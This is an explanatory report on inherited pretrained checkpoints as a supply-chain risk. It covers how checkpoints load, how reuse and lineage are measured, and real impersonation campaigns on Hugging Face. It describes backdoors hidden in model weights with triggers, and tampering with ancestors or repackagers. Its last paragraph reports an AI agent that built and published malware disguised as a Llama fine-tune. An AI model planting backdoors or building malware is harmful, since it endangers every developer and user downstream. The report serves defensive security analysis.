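# Inherited pretrained checkpoints as a supply-chain risk for language model applications

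## What a model checkpoint is and how an application loads one

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how it is likely to continue. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its makers adjust during training. A checkpoint is a model's saved weights, along with the files a computer needs to run them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that training a model from scratch takes more resources than any other way of producing a checkpoint, and that typically only a few organisations do it. Other developers start from a checkpoint that one of those organisations has published, which they usually download from a model hub, a site for sharing checkpoints. The usual hub for openly published weights belongs to Hugging Face, a company that Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026.

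An application built on a downloaded checkpoint inherits whatever the checkpoint's makers, or anyone who handled it after them, put into it. A tampered checkpoint is one whose weights or other files someone has deliberately altered to harm its users. Security engineers call a product's outside components its software supply chain, so a tampered checkpoint is a supply-chain risk.

### Base and instruct checkpoints

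Before text reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model combines these numbers with its weights, layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

In pretraining, the model's makers run this calculation over a huge collection of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve predictions of the next token. They save a base checkpoint at the end of this stage. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with worked examples, preferences or rewards. An instruct checkpoint is one that the publisher has post-trained to follow instructions. Both kinds of model only continue a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, but post-training changes which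 continuation is likely.

The guide gives an example with Zephyr-7B, an instruct checkpoint that descends from the base checkpoint Mistral-7B. The model is instructed to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. In the recorded output, Zephyr answers in pirate dialect that the number is none, because helicopters are flying machines and not food. As a hypothetical comparison, Mistral-7B, given the same question as plain text, might well continue with a second silly question, as if the first were the start of a list on a web page. A developer who plans no post-training will therefore normally choose an instruct checkpoint, and so inherit the publisher's decisions about tone, refusals and much else.

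### What a repository contains

On a hub, each checkpoint has a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes. Hugging Face's *Loading models* uses "checkpoint" for the weights alone and "architecture" for the model structure they belong to. For security, it is more useful to count the accompanying files as part of the checkpoint, because some of them are programs.

| Part | Contents | Data or executed |
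|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learnt in training, in one file or several, often with an index of which file holds which weights | Data in the safetensors and GGUF formats; a pickle file can run code as it loads |
| Configuration | Number of layers, size of the vocabulary and similar settings | Data, but the loading library uses it to choose which model code to run |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting up text | Data |
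| Chat template | A short script that arranges messages into the text the model reads | Executed whenever the application formats a conversation |
| Python code (some repositories only) | The definition of a model that the loading library does not include | Executed if the developer permits it |
| Model card | A description for human readers | Data |

The chat template is a script written in a templating language called Jinja. It is easy to overlook because it often sits as a line of text inside a tokenizer settings file. Hugging Face publishes an engine, *@huggingface/jinja*, that parses and runs such scripts.

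Three file formats matter for the weights. Pickle is Python's general method for converting objects to bytes and back, and Python's *pickle* documentation warns that loading malicious pickle data can execute arbitrary code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face built to remove that danger, consists of a plain-text header of at most 100 megabytes followed by the raw numbers. GGUF, specified in ggml's *gguf.md*, packs the numbers and everything else needed for loading into a single file, for programs that run models with the GGML library.

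Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that safetensors has become the default format on the company's hub. This closes one of the routes by which attackers can run code through model files, but it protects only the loading step, so a safetensors file can still contain weights trained to misbehave. A GGUF file usually stores the chat template under a metadata key, as NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* describes. The GGUF specification also provides text fields for the model's author and the person who compressed it, and whoever writes the file decides what goes into them.

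### One load call, from the name to the first answer

A developer can load `mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1` with one line of code using Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. To get the model's first answer, the developer relies on more people than one might expect.

Loading a checkpoint begins with its name, which consists of the publisher's account, a slash and the repository's title. The developer has probably copied the name from a web page or a colleague's code, and so is trusting that the source has it right and that the account belongs to the organisation it is named after.

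The library turns the name into a web address at the hub. In an older release of the download client (Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*), the address combines the repository name, a version and a file name. At this step, the developer trusts the hub's operator to return the files the publisher uploaded and to keep strangers out of the publisher's account.

The line of code above gives no version, so the client fetches the latest files from the "main" branch, the default described in Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. Uploads also go to "main" unless the publisher chooses otherwise, according to the command-line guide in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. The same line can therefore fetch different files next month, and the developer is trusting everyone who can write to the repository, now or later.

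Pinning fixes the exact version of a checkpoint that an application loads, so the application no longer depends on what the publisher uploads later. The hub gives every recorded state of a repository a 40-character commit hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the files changes. The developer pins a version by putting its hash in the call that loads the checkpoint. A version label such as "v1.0" is weaker, because the publisher can move it to other files. Pinning doesn't protect against a checkpoint that was already bad when the developer pinned it.

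The client then downloads the checkpoint. Large files may come from a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that hold copies. The network stores each file under its hash, but the older client's ordinary download routine checks only the file's length and reports an error if it differs from the expected number of bytes. This check catches a broken transfer but not a file of the right length with the wrong contents, so the developer trusts the hub, the network and the encrypted connection between them and the machine. Hugging Face has since added a storage system, Xet, in which the client requests a file by its hash and assembles it from chunks.

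The files then go into a cache, a directory on the developer's machine, so that later loads don't require another download. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the client finds a cached file by translating the version label into a commit hash and opening the folder for that commit. If the file is there, the client uses it, and no step in the procedure recomputes the file's hash. A contributor to the client, hanouticelina (2025), proposed a separate command that compares cached files with the checksums on the hub, but somebody has to run it. Without such a check, the developer is trusting every person and program able to write to that directory. Other software uses the same cache layout, including vLLM and llama.cpp, two popular programs for running models, so a single altered file could reach several applications on one machine.

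Loading a checkpoint into memory runs other people's code. The library reads the configuration, selects the matching model code, builds an empty model and fills it with the weights. In one Hugging Face example, six files hold 28,966,928,384 bytes of weights, or about 7.2 billion weights at four bytes each. The library includes the code for most well-known models, so the developer is trusting its maintainers and the maintainers of everything it depends on. That is a large group. Cesarano and Monperrus traced a reference collection of 48 open-source AI projects to 11,508 packages.

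Sometimes the model code is in the repository instead. Transformers runs it only if the developer sets the `trust_remote_code` option, which lets the publisher's code run on the developer's machine. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still tells developers to take care, and recommends pinning a commit hash so that the code cannot change after they have looked at it.

When a user types a message, the template engine arranges it into the format the model expects, the tokenizer converts the text into numbers, and the model starts producing tokens. Developers have good reason to run the template that comes with the model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base checkpoint but mark the beginning and end of a message differently, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make the answers drastically worse. The developer therefore trusts the template's author, who controls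 the text around the user's words, and everyone who shaped the weights by pretraining, post-training or converting the model. Loading the model without an error shows that the files fit together, but no step in this process tests how the model behaves.

### Checkpoints made from other checkpoints

Publishers often build a checkpoint from someone else's, and five methods are common. Fine-tuning trains an existing checkpoint further on a smaller dataset, for a particular task or behaviour. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, and it works reliably only with the exact checkpoint it was trained for. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, so the 29 gigabytes in the example above would shrink to about 3.6 at four bits per weight. Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints, for instance by averaging them, without new training.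 Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", passing on behaviour without copying weights.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes these relations as a directed graph. Each model or dataset is a node, with an arrow from it to anything made from it. A node's parents are one arrow upstream, and its ancestors are all the nodes that lead to it through one or more arrows. For checkpoints, a derivative is any model made from an ancestor by fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or adding an adapter. An application developer is at the end of such a path and generally knows the parent, perhaps the grandparent, and little beyond that. As-is reuse means running the inherited checkpoint without training it further.

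The graph is hard to reconstruct from the finished model. Hopkins and colleagues compare ordinary components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Formally, different sets of operations on the parent nodes can produce a final model with the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not determine how the model was made. A developer therefore cannot simply take a model apart to find out whether it descends from a suspect ancestor.

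### How far the comparison with software libraries holds

Loading a checkpoint is much like using a software library. Programmers have long fetched libraries by name from a public registry, chosen versions, kept local copies and depended indirectly on the work of strangers. The same precautions apply to checkpoints. For example, a hash detects a changed checkpoint file as reliably as a changed library.

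It is harder to find out what a checkpoint does than what an open-source library does. A programmer can read the library's source code and look for a line that sends passwords to a stranger. Few users do, but one who finds a problem can warn the rest. Cesarano and Monperrus class scripts, templates and configuration files as symbolic artifacts, whose behaviour people can work out by inspecting them. Weights are trained artifacts, and although anybody can open the file and see billions of numbers, inspection alone does not reveal how the model will behave.

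This matters most for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, the trigger, which might be a particular phrase in the prompt. In a library, a backdoor is code that a reader could come across. In a model it is spread over weights that look like any others, and a tester who never happens to supply the trigger sees a normal model. Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate:

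attack success rate = triggered trials in which the hidden behaviour appears ÷ all triggered trials

If 90 of 100 prompts with the trigger produce the behaviour, the rate is 90%. This rate does not cover prompts without the trigger, so a study also needs to check whether the model behaves normally on those.

Besides reading the source code, software engineers can check for tampering with a reproducible build, in which the same source code in the same environment always yields the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes, and a mismatch exposes tampering in the original build. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that training does not allow this check because graphics processors finish their work in a varying order, and adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Over millions of training steps these tiny differences grow, until two untampered runs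 of the same procedure end in different weights. A mismatch between an original checkpoint and a repeated run therefore does not show that the original was tampered with.

The paper's example is an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint. The checkpoint's hash and the cluster's records of its own work are both correct. A digital signature would also be valid, since it shows who vouched for a file and not how the model was trained. The paper's partial solution relies on steps that give identical results when repeated, such as preparing the data or quantising finished weights. An outsider with the inputs can rerun those steps and compare hashes, but users still have to take the training run itself on trust.

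## Reuse without post-training and how many applications share one ancestor

The reach of one tampered checkpoint depends on how many applications run inherited weights without further training, and on how many of them share an ancestor. Researchers have studied both indirectly, by reading public code, counting downloads and asking developers what they do.

Reusing a model as is means leaving its weights unchanged, even if the developer writes pages of instructions for it, connects it to a search engine and filters its answers. Anything that somebody hid in the weights is therefore still there when the application starts.

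### Three cases of as-is reuse

Some applications run a raw base checkpoint. The most obvious use is text completion, as when a code editor sends the model the lines a programmer has typed and offers the continuation. A base checkpoint can also score existing text, because it assigns a probability to every token, and it can produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and let a search engine find related documents. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang et al., 2025) describes developers who use BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, to rank candidate image captions by fluency. Such a program displays no text written by BERT, so tampering would show up only as odd caption rankings.

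A chatbot or summariser is more likely to run another party's instruct checkpoint unchanged. The developer writes a prompt that sets the model's task and tone, and inherits the publisher's post-training along with the weights.

In other applications the developer downloads a repackaged copy, which a third party has converted to another format and usually quantised so that it fits on a laptop or a phone. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) lists the ten most downloaded models among those that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. Two of the ten are conversions of small instruct checkpoints, one from Meta's Llama 3.2 series and one from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and their names indicate four-bit weights. A developer who runs one of these depends on whoever converted it as well as on everyone who trained the model. The developer can't check the copy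 against the original publisher's hash, because conversion changes the weight files.

A "base" model may answer questions tolerably well without post-training if its publisher mixed instructions and model answers into the pretraining text. An application that runs such a model still reuses it as is, whatever the publisher calls it, because the test is whether the application's developer trained it. But the "base" label misleads about what the developer inherits, because it suggests that the model has not yet learned to follow instructions. Since this model learned to do so during pretraining, anyone able to alter the pretraining data could have taught it a harmful response to an instruction at that stage.

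A developer who trains a small classifier on the model's embeddings and leaves the inherited weights unchanged is still reusing the language model as is, and the classifier is the developer's own work. Training an adapter creates a derivative, because the adapter changes the model's internal computation. A developer who downloads the original model and quantises it has trained nothing, and has one fewer party to trust than a developer who downloads a stranger's quantised copy.

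### What public code shows about reuse

Yasmin and colleagues made the most detailed study of how projects use the models they download. They started with 28,575 GitHub projects that load a model from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, another public collection. From those with at least 100 stars, they drew a random sample of 650. In 401 of these, a pretrained model provided the project's main function. Most of the others were toolkits and tutorials. The researchers searched the 401 projects for the lines that load a model, traced the function calls from those lines, and read the code by hand where the search was inconclusive. They found 1,059 uses of 381 different models.

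Yasmin and colleagues found that adapting a model was far more common than using it as is, but this comparison doesn't show how many projects train the models they download. They define adaptation as adjusting a model's structure or parameters without extra training, for instance by attaching a new output layer, and they treat fine-tuning as a separate stage. A project can therefore count as adapting a model while leaving every inherited weight beneath the new layer unchanged.

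The sample also predates most of the language models now in use. The list of projects dates from July 2023 and the code from February 2024, and nearly two-thirds of the models appeared between 2019 and 2022. Under half of the 381 models were language models, and only 15.3% had the decoder-only design behind current chatbots. A model like BERT needs an added output layer to classify text, so developers routinely attach one. An instruct checkpoint can already answer questions, so a chatbot developer has less reason to alter it. As-is reuse is probably more common among today's language model applications than among these 401 projects, although the sample is too old to confirm this.

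Download data offer weak support. Longpre and colleagues had annotators label the training methods of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Models with instruction fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, accounted for 0.1% of downloads up to 2022 and 6.5% in 2025. These percentages include image, audio and video models, so the share among text-generating models must be considerably higher. The increase shows that ready-made instruct checkpoints have become popular, but people who download them may still fine-tune them.

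Companies seldom publish their products' code, so a search of GitHub misses much of what the public uses. Direct counts of raw base checkpoints in production are especially scarce. The closest proxy in the download data is text embedding and classification models, which made up 22.9% of downloads in 2025, but some of these models were fine-tuned to produce better embeddings.

The code does clearly show that projects often depend on several models. In the sample, 208 projects used more than one. In 149 of them, users could choose from a list of interchangeable models, and in 92 the models did different jobs (some projects had both arrangements). A few of these extra models check the work of others. For example, programs built on the image generator Stable Diffusion often include a second model that blocks indecent pictures. This safety checker is also an inherited model, and tampering with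 it could switch off a protection, but developers may not think of it as part of their supply chain.

The records of these dependencies are poor. Of the 401 projects, 236 named their models only in the source code, and only 85 listed every model in a configuration file or the documentation. Projects normally list their software libraries, by contrast, in a standard machine-readable file. If a checkpoint turned out to be bad, the maintainers of most of these projects would have to search their code to learn whether they used it. Even that search might miss it if the program picks its model at runtime, from a setting or a user's choice.

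### Models stay in place while their files can change

Once developers have adopted a model, they tend to keep it. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, collected 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects and compared consecutive releases to find which models had been added, removed or replaced. Projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, or about 14%. The same projects changed their software libraries about three times as often.

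Most of the changes were additions. Projects usually added their first model late in development, then added more while keeping the old ones. The researchers also read 209 documents, such as commit messages and release notes, to find out why developers changed models. The most common reason was new functionality. Another was doubt about a model already in use. In one project, developers tested how well their existing text processing handled new languages by adding a multilingual version of BERT, which gave the project a second inherited model.

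The effect of this slow turnover depends on when the tampering happens. If a checkpoint had already been tampered with when the developer chose it, the application may carry it through many releases, since developers rarely revisit the choice. Library updates often remove old security flaws as a side effect, but a project that never replaces its model doesn't get this benefit.

If somebody tampers with a checkpoint after a developer has chosen it, whether the application loads the altered weights depends on whether the developer pinned a version. Yasmin and colleagues found that only 47 of their 401 projects (12%) specified a version of any model. Banyongrakkul and colleagues counted additions, removals and exchanges of models, which do not include a publisher's upload of new files under an old name. An application's release history can therefore look stable while its weights change.

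Programmers do not seem to regard model versioning as a pressing problem. Yasmin and colleagues point out that earlier surveys of developers' difficulties with pretrained models hardly mention versions, and they call missing version numbers a latent risk. An unpinned model causes no trouble until its files change for the worse.

### What developers check before they adopt a model

In April and May 2026, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who had used such models in programs on GitHub. About 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers replied. People who answer a long questionnaire about documentation and model history probably care about those things more than most, so the true rates of checking may well be lower than the figures below.

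The consumers chose models mainly on practical grounds. When asked which information was critical, 40.3% named the model's size, 37.5% its documentation, a quarter disclosure of the base model, and 12.5% a known organisation as the publisher. A larger share of producers, 48.8%, called disclosure of the base model critical, perhaps because they build new models on existing ones, whose licences may bind them.

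Each respondent picked three main risks of reusing a model, and 18.9% of consumers and 22.0% of producers included security flaws in the weights or code. Far more consumers (42.1%) worried that the model would perform worse than its publisher claimed. Only 6.3% chose hidden upstream dependencies, the risk that an unknown ancestor poses.

The survey also asked how respondents verify the base model that they work with:

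| Evidence | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the platform, such as tags and model cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| Reputation of the organisation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Reading the tags and model card is the most popular check and the easiest to defeat, because whoever uploads a checkpoint writes them, and a careful attacker would copy the description of a genuine model. Publications and reputation are better evidence about the organisation, but they apply only to its own files, not to a copy obtained from someone else. Even the respondents who inspected weights could have learnt little about hidden behaviour that way.

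Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. Ajibode and colleagues attribute this more to missing information than to indifference, and the obstacles respondents reported support this explanation. Undocumented base models hindered 40.0% of producers and 45.3% of consumers, and similar numbers complained that the information was scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and research papers. Producers blamed lack of time for gaps in their own documentation, and only 22.0% of them had fully documented more than 80% of their models.

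These gaps matter most after someone discovers a flaw in a parent model. When respondents suspected such a flaw, both groups relied more on testing their own product than on tracing which products descended from the flawed model. Testing is sensible if the flaw is a bias that shows up in ordinary tests, but it is a poor substitute for tracing if the flaw is a backdoor, because knowing the model's ancestry may be the only warning its users get.

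### Downloads and the new layer of repackagers

Downloads are the broadest evidence on what people run because they cover private users as well as public code. Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and analysed 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads in total. They counted each user at most once a day per model and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads.

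Even with this cleaning, downloads are an imperfect measure of use. The testing system of vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for its own sake. To limit such distortions, the researchers often counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This is a problem for studying supply chains because it hides old models in old applications, which are the ones that nobody has looked at for years. Download counts also miss copies made afterwards, so a company that downloads a checkpoint once and copies it to a thousand servers may count as a single user.

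A layer of intermediaries has grown up between model makers and users. In the download records, three accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of recent downloads. They mostly convert other people's models, by quantising them or changing their format, to run in particular programs or on particular kinds of computer. Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads, and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer in second place, had 9.6%. Quantised models of all kinds rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

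The growth happened because the average downloaded model grew much faster than the capacity of most people's computers, from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025. The median hardly changed, and was 406 million in 2025. Someone who wants to run a large model on a small machine needs a compressed copy, and downloading one is quicker than making it. Longpre and colleagues compare the repackagers to cloud providers, as infrastructure that lets ordinary users run new models.

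A repackager's account would be an unusually valuable target for an attacker because it holds copies of models from many unrelated families. A break-in there could reach users of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek at once without changing the originals. The family tree doesn't show this risk, because the repackager appears in it as many small branches. Nothing suggests that any of the three accounts has published a tampered file, but their share of downloads shows how many users would depend on them to stay honest and secure.

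Over the same period, the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Outsiders can search available training data for suspicious material, but for most downloads they can no longer do this. Even when the data is available, it does not prove that a checkpoint is clean, because an attacker could alter the weights after training or omit the poisoned documents from the published collection.

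Before late 2022, the hundred largest developers accounted for over 90% of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI together for 40% to 60%. The share going to developers outside the top twenty later grew from 20% to more than half. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, largely because of DeepSeek and Qwen, which together took 14% of downloads in the most recent year. No single repository dominates. DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded of the models less than a year old, had 2.8%. An attacker who altered the files of one repository would directly reach only a small share of users, but could reach more through models derived from it.

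### Family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Publishers on the site can state that a model is a fine-tune, quantisation, adapter or merge of another, and the researchers built a graph from these statements.

IBM's Granite 3.1 had a modest family of 147 models over five generations when the researchers took their snapshot. The base model had 18 children: 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantisations. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and almost all the remaining models descended from them. Across the hub, too, quantised models are far less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants. A harmful quantised copy therefore mainly threatens the people who run it, while a harmful fine-tune near the top of the tree could affect many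 descendants.

Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but such cases are rare. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, also found a maximum depth of 40, though most of the families they traced had no more than two generations of fine-tuning. For a typical application, the chain's length is less of a problem than the quality of the records along it.

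Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had a card containing a phrase like "automatically generated". The licence changed in 15% of the parent-child pairs, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in violation of the parent's terms. If licence terms that publishers must pass on are lost this often, a security warning attached to an ancestor would probably often be lost too.

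Ma and colleagues come closest to connecting applications with the ancestry of their models. They collected 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face, of which 2,008 listed the models they used, naming 2,975 models in total. The researchers then followed fine-tuning records to these models' ancestors and descendants, and ended with 109,211 models. In this set, 161 base models, each with a wide tree of derivatives, accounted for 98,436 descendants, or 90.1% of all the models in the study.

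This is strong evidence of concentration among models, but it does not mean that 161 base models support 90% of applications. The 98,436 descendants are other models on the hub, and many may have no users. The collection method also favours large families, because it starts with models in use and gathers all their descendants, so any popular ancestor it includes adds a huge number of relatives.

Direct use by applications was much more spread out. The most widely used model, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, appeared in 64 applications, about 3% of those that listed their models. An image-text model from OpenAI followed with 60, and 2,059 of the 2,975 models were each used by only one application. Yet 42.8% of the directly used models were fine-tunes of other models, so two applications that name different models may still share an ancestor. The true share of applications per ancestor lies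 somewhere between the earlier, more concentrated figures and these. Many of the applications were small public demonstrations, and 2,498 had no more than 50 likes, so commercial products may use models differently.

The family trees include only relationships that publishers have recorded, so an unacknowledged copy looks like a new family. Laufer and colleagues also treat each size of a model as the root of its own family, so Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion count as unrelated. That is correct for an attack that tampers with one finished file. But an attacker who got into the publisher's account, or into training data that several sizes share, could reach all of those families together, and the counts understate the concentration for attacks of this kind.

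### How far one tampered ancestor could reach

A small invented example shows how concentration translates into risk. Suppose that every application descends from exactly one of four ancestors, which hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of applications. An attacker tampers with one ancestor, and every application that descends from it counts as reached. The result depends on how the attacker chooses:

| Choice of ancestor | Calculation | Applications reached |
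|---|---|---|
| At random, each equally likely | (40 + 30 + 20 + 10) ÷ 4 | 25% on average |
| At random, in proportion to use | 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 30% on average |
| The largest | The largest share | 40% |

In the middle row, the attacker chooses an ancestor with probability proportional to its use. The attacker therefore hits the largest ancestor with probability 0.4 and then reaches 0.4 of all applications, which contributes 0.4 × 0.4 to the average. The other three ancestors contribute in the same way. This might happen if the attacker wanted to get into one particular company's application and tampered with whatever ancestor it had. More companies use the large ancestors, so those get hit more often, and every other application built on the same ancestor is affected too.

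This sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. Longpre and colleagues apply it to downloads. In the example, it is also the probability that two applications picked at random share an ancestor, so an index of 0.30 means that 30% of pairs would be exposed to the same tampering.

With n ancestors, the equal-chance average is always 1/n, however unequal the shares are. The index adds the effect of inequality:

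sum of squared shares = 1/n + n × variance of the shares

In the example, the variance is 0.0125, and four times that is 0.05, the difference between 25% and 30%. If each of the four ancestors held 25%, the variance would be zero and every choice would reach 25%.

Adding more alternatives helps little against an attacker who can pick the target. Suppose the largest ancestor keeps its 40%, but there are now nine others instead of three, and those nine share the rest equally. The equal-chance average falls from 25% to 10%, and the sum of squares from 30% to 20%, but an attacker who picks the largest ancestor still reaches 40%. A hub with two million models is therefore no safer than one with a hundred if the same few models underlie most applications.

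These figures would differ in real supply chains. If the attacker replaces the files after publication, applications pinned to an earlier version are unaffected. If the 12% pinning rate in Yasmin and colleagues' sample held in all four families, the largest figure would drop from 40% to about 35%, and the attack would reach only those applications that download the files again. But an application that uses several models, or a merged model with parents from two families, depends on more than one ancestor, which raises the shares so that they add up to more than 100%. If the ancestors with 40% and 20% were two sizes of one publisher's model, a break-in at that publisher could reach 60% of applications. A repackager that supplied a quarter of the applications in every family could reach 25% without altering any ancestor.

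All of these figures describe exposure to the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning or compression may weaken the behaviour before it reaches an application, and some applications may never meet the conditions that trigger it. Applications that reuse the ancestor unchanged skip those steps, so the share of such reuse matters a great deal. Unfortunately, the available counts are very rough.

### Whether popular models are safer because more people watch them

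One objection is that the most popular ancestor is not the attacker's best choice. More people use a popular model, test it, fine-tune it and publish complaints about it, so tampering should come to light sooner. People have long used a version of this argument to justify trusting open-source software.

Let d be the probability that somebody discovers the tampering in an ancestor before any application loads it. The attacker's expected reach is then the ancestor's share multiplied by (1 − d). Suppose that people watch only the largest ancestor in the example. With d at 0.5, its expected reach falls from 40% to 20%, and the attacker does better with the second ancestor, at 30%. The second ancestor becomes the better target once d exceeds 0.25, and even the smallest becomes a better target than the largest once d exceeds 0.75. Moderate vigilance is thus enough to make an attacker choose a smaller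 ancestor, but this reduces the attacker's expected reach only slightly if the next ancestor is nearly as large and nobody is watching it.

No study has measured d, and the evidence on how closely people check models is not very encouraging. Only about one in seven of the consumers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey verified a base model by manual audit or by inspecting its weights. Ma and colleagues searched public discussions of models on Hugging Face and GitHub for reports of 13 kinds of risk, and found 325 genuine reports among 3,919 candidates. Most concerned general security, privacy or false answers, and only three concerned adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. Attacks may be rare, or users may seldom recognise them. Ma and colleagues also note that malicious models on public hubs have got past security scans, so automatic scanning doesn't fully make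 up for the lack of human attention.

The objection is strongest for harm that any user might notice. If a popular instruct checkpoint began insulting users, they would complain within hours, and the publisher could withdraw the files. A backdoor gives users much less evidence of a problem, and a million satisfied users who never supply the trigger make the checkpoint look more trustworthy than it is.

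People also scrutinize particular files rather than every copy of a model. They may examine Meta's original release of a Llama model closely and never look at the four-bit copy they run. An attacker who tampered with a well-known repackager's copy would benefit from the original's popularity and face little of its scrutiny.

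## Getting the wrong checkpoint under a trusted name

When two developers say they use the same model, they may mean that they load it by the same name, that they got it from the same publisher, or that their files are identical bit for bit. If the publisher is honest and the hub is secure, it rarely matters which they mean. An attacker who wants to pass off one checkpoint as another relies on cases where one of these is true but another isn't.

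### Name, publisher and bytes

The hub decides which files to send when someone asks for a checkpoint by name. The publisher is the person or organisation in control of the account in that name. The bytes are the contents of the files. For practical purposes, two files with the same SHA-256 hash, a widely used kind, have the same bytes. Any of the three can stay the same while another changes:

| What happens | Name | Publisher | Bytes |
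|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher uploads new files to the "main" branch | Same | Same | Different |
| A stranger takes over an abandoned account name and uploads other files | Same | Different | Different |
| The publisher moves a repository to a new account | Different | Same | Same |
| Somebody else uploads an exact copy | Different | Different | Same |

In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five repositories of malicious GGUF files, which Hugging Face then disabled. Two days after the report, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified one of the files under a different title on Ollama, another site for sharing models. The SHA-256 hashes matched, and anyone with the hash could recognise the file under any name. The file was still available on Ollama, where its page showed 173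 downloads.

Hashes are less useful for recognising legitimate copies. A different hash doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the model, because a legitimate conversion also changes the hash. A commit hash changes even when the publisher only corrects a spelling mistake in the model card.

### Impersonation

An impersonator opens a new account and imitates a known publisher or model. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes earlier cases on Hugging Face in which attackers registered accounts resembling those of well-known organisations. Attackers had already used this trick in the public Python and JavaScript package registries.

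OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text so that a program can remove it, in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The genuine repository is `openai/privacy-filter`. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an imitation, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script installed a program that steals passwords.

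Many visitors probably found the copy in the hub's list of trending models, where it reached first place with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Few could have reached it by mistyping "openai", because "Open-OSS" is too different.

HiddenLayer considered the download and like counts "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fit neither pattern. HiddenLayer published no similar analysis of the downloads, but 244,000 would mean more than 13,500 an hour, a high rate for a repository from an unknown account. Even a genuine download did no harm unless the user also ran the script on Windows. The download count therefore doesn't show how many victims there were, and nobody has established that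 number.

In October 2026, another security company, Pluto Security, reported a longer campaign. Antipov (2026) summarised its findings in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. Since September, the attacker had used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

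The false Qwen2 repositories had over 32,000 downloads in total. One called `qwen2-tiny` accounted for 28,412 of them, and it contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server. Pluto's researchers warned that downloads do not equal infected servers, but there is other evidence of real victims. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later. The campaign evidently worked, but the income suggests that it did so on a much smaller scale than the download count implies.

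Hugging Face reacted faster to a third case, in November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published a fake fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.2. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the campaign on the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

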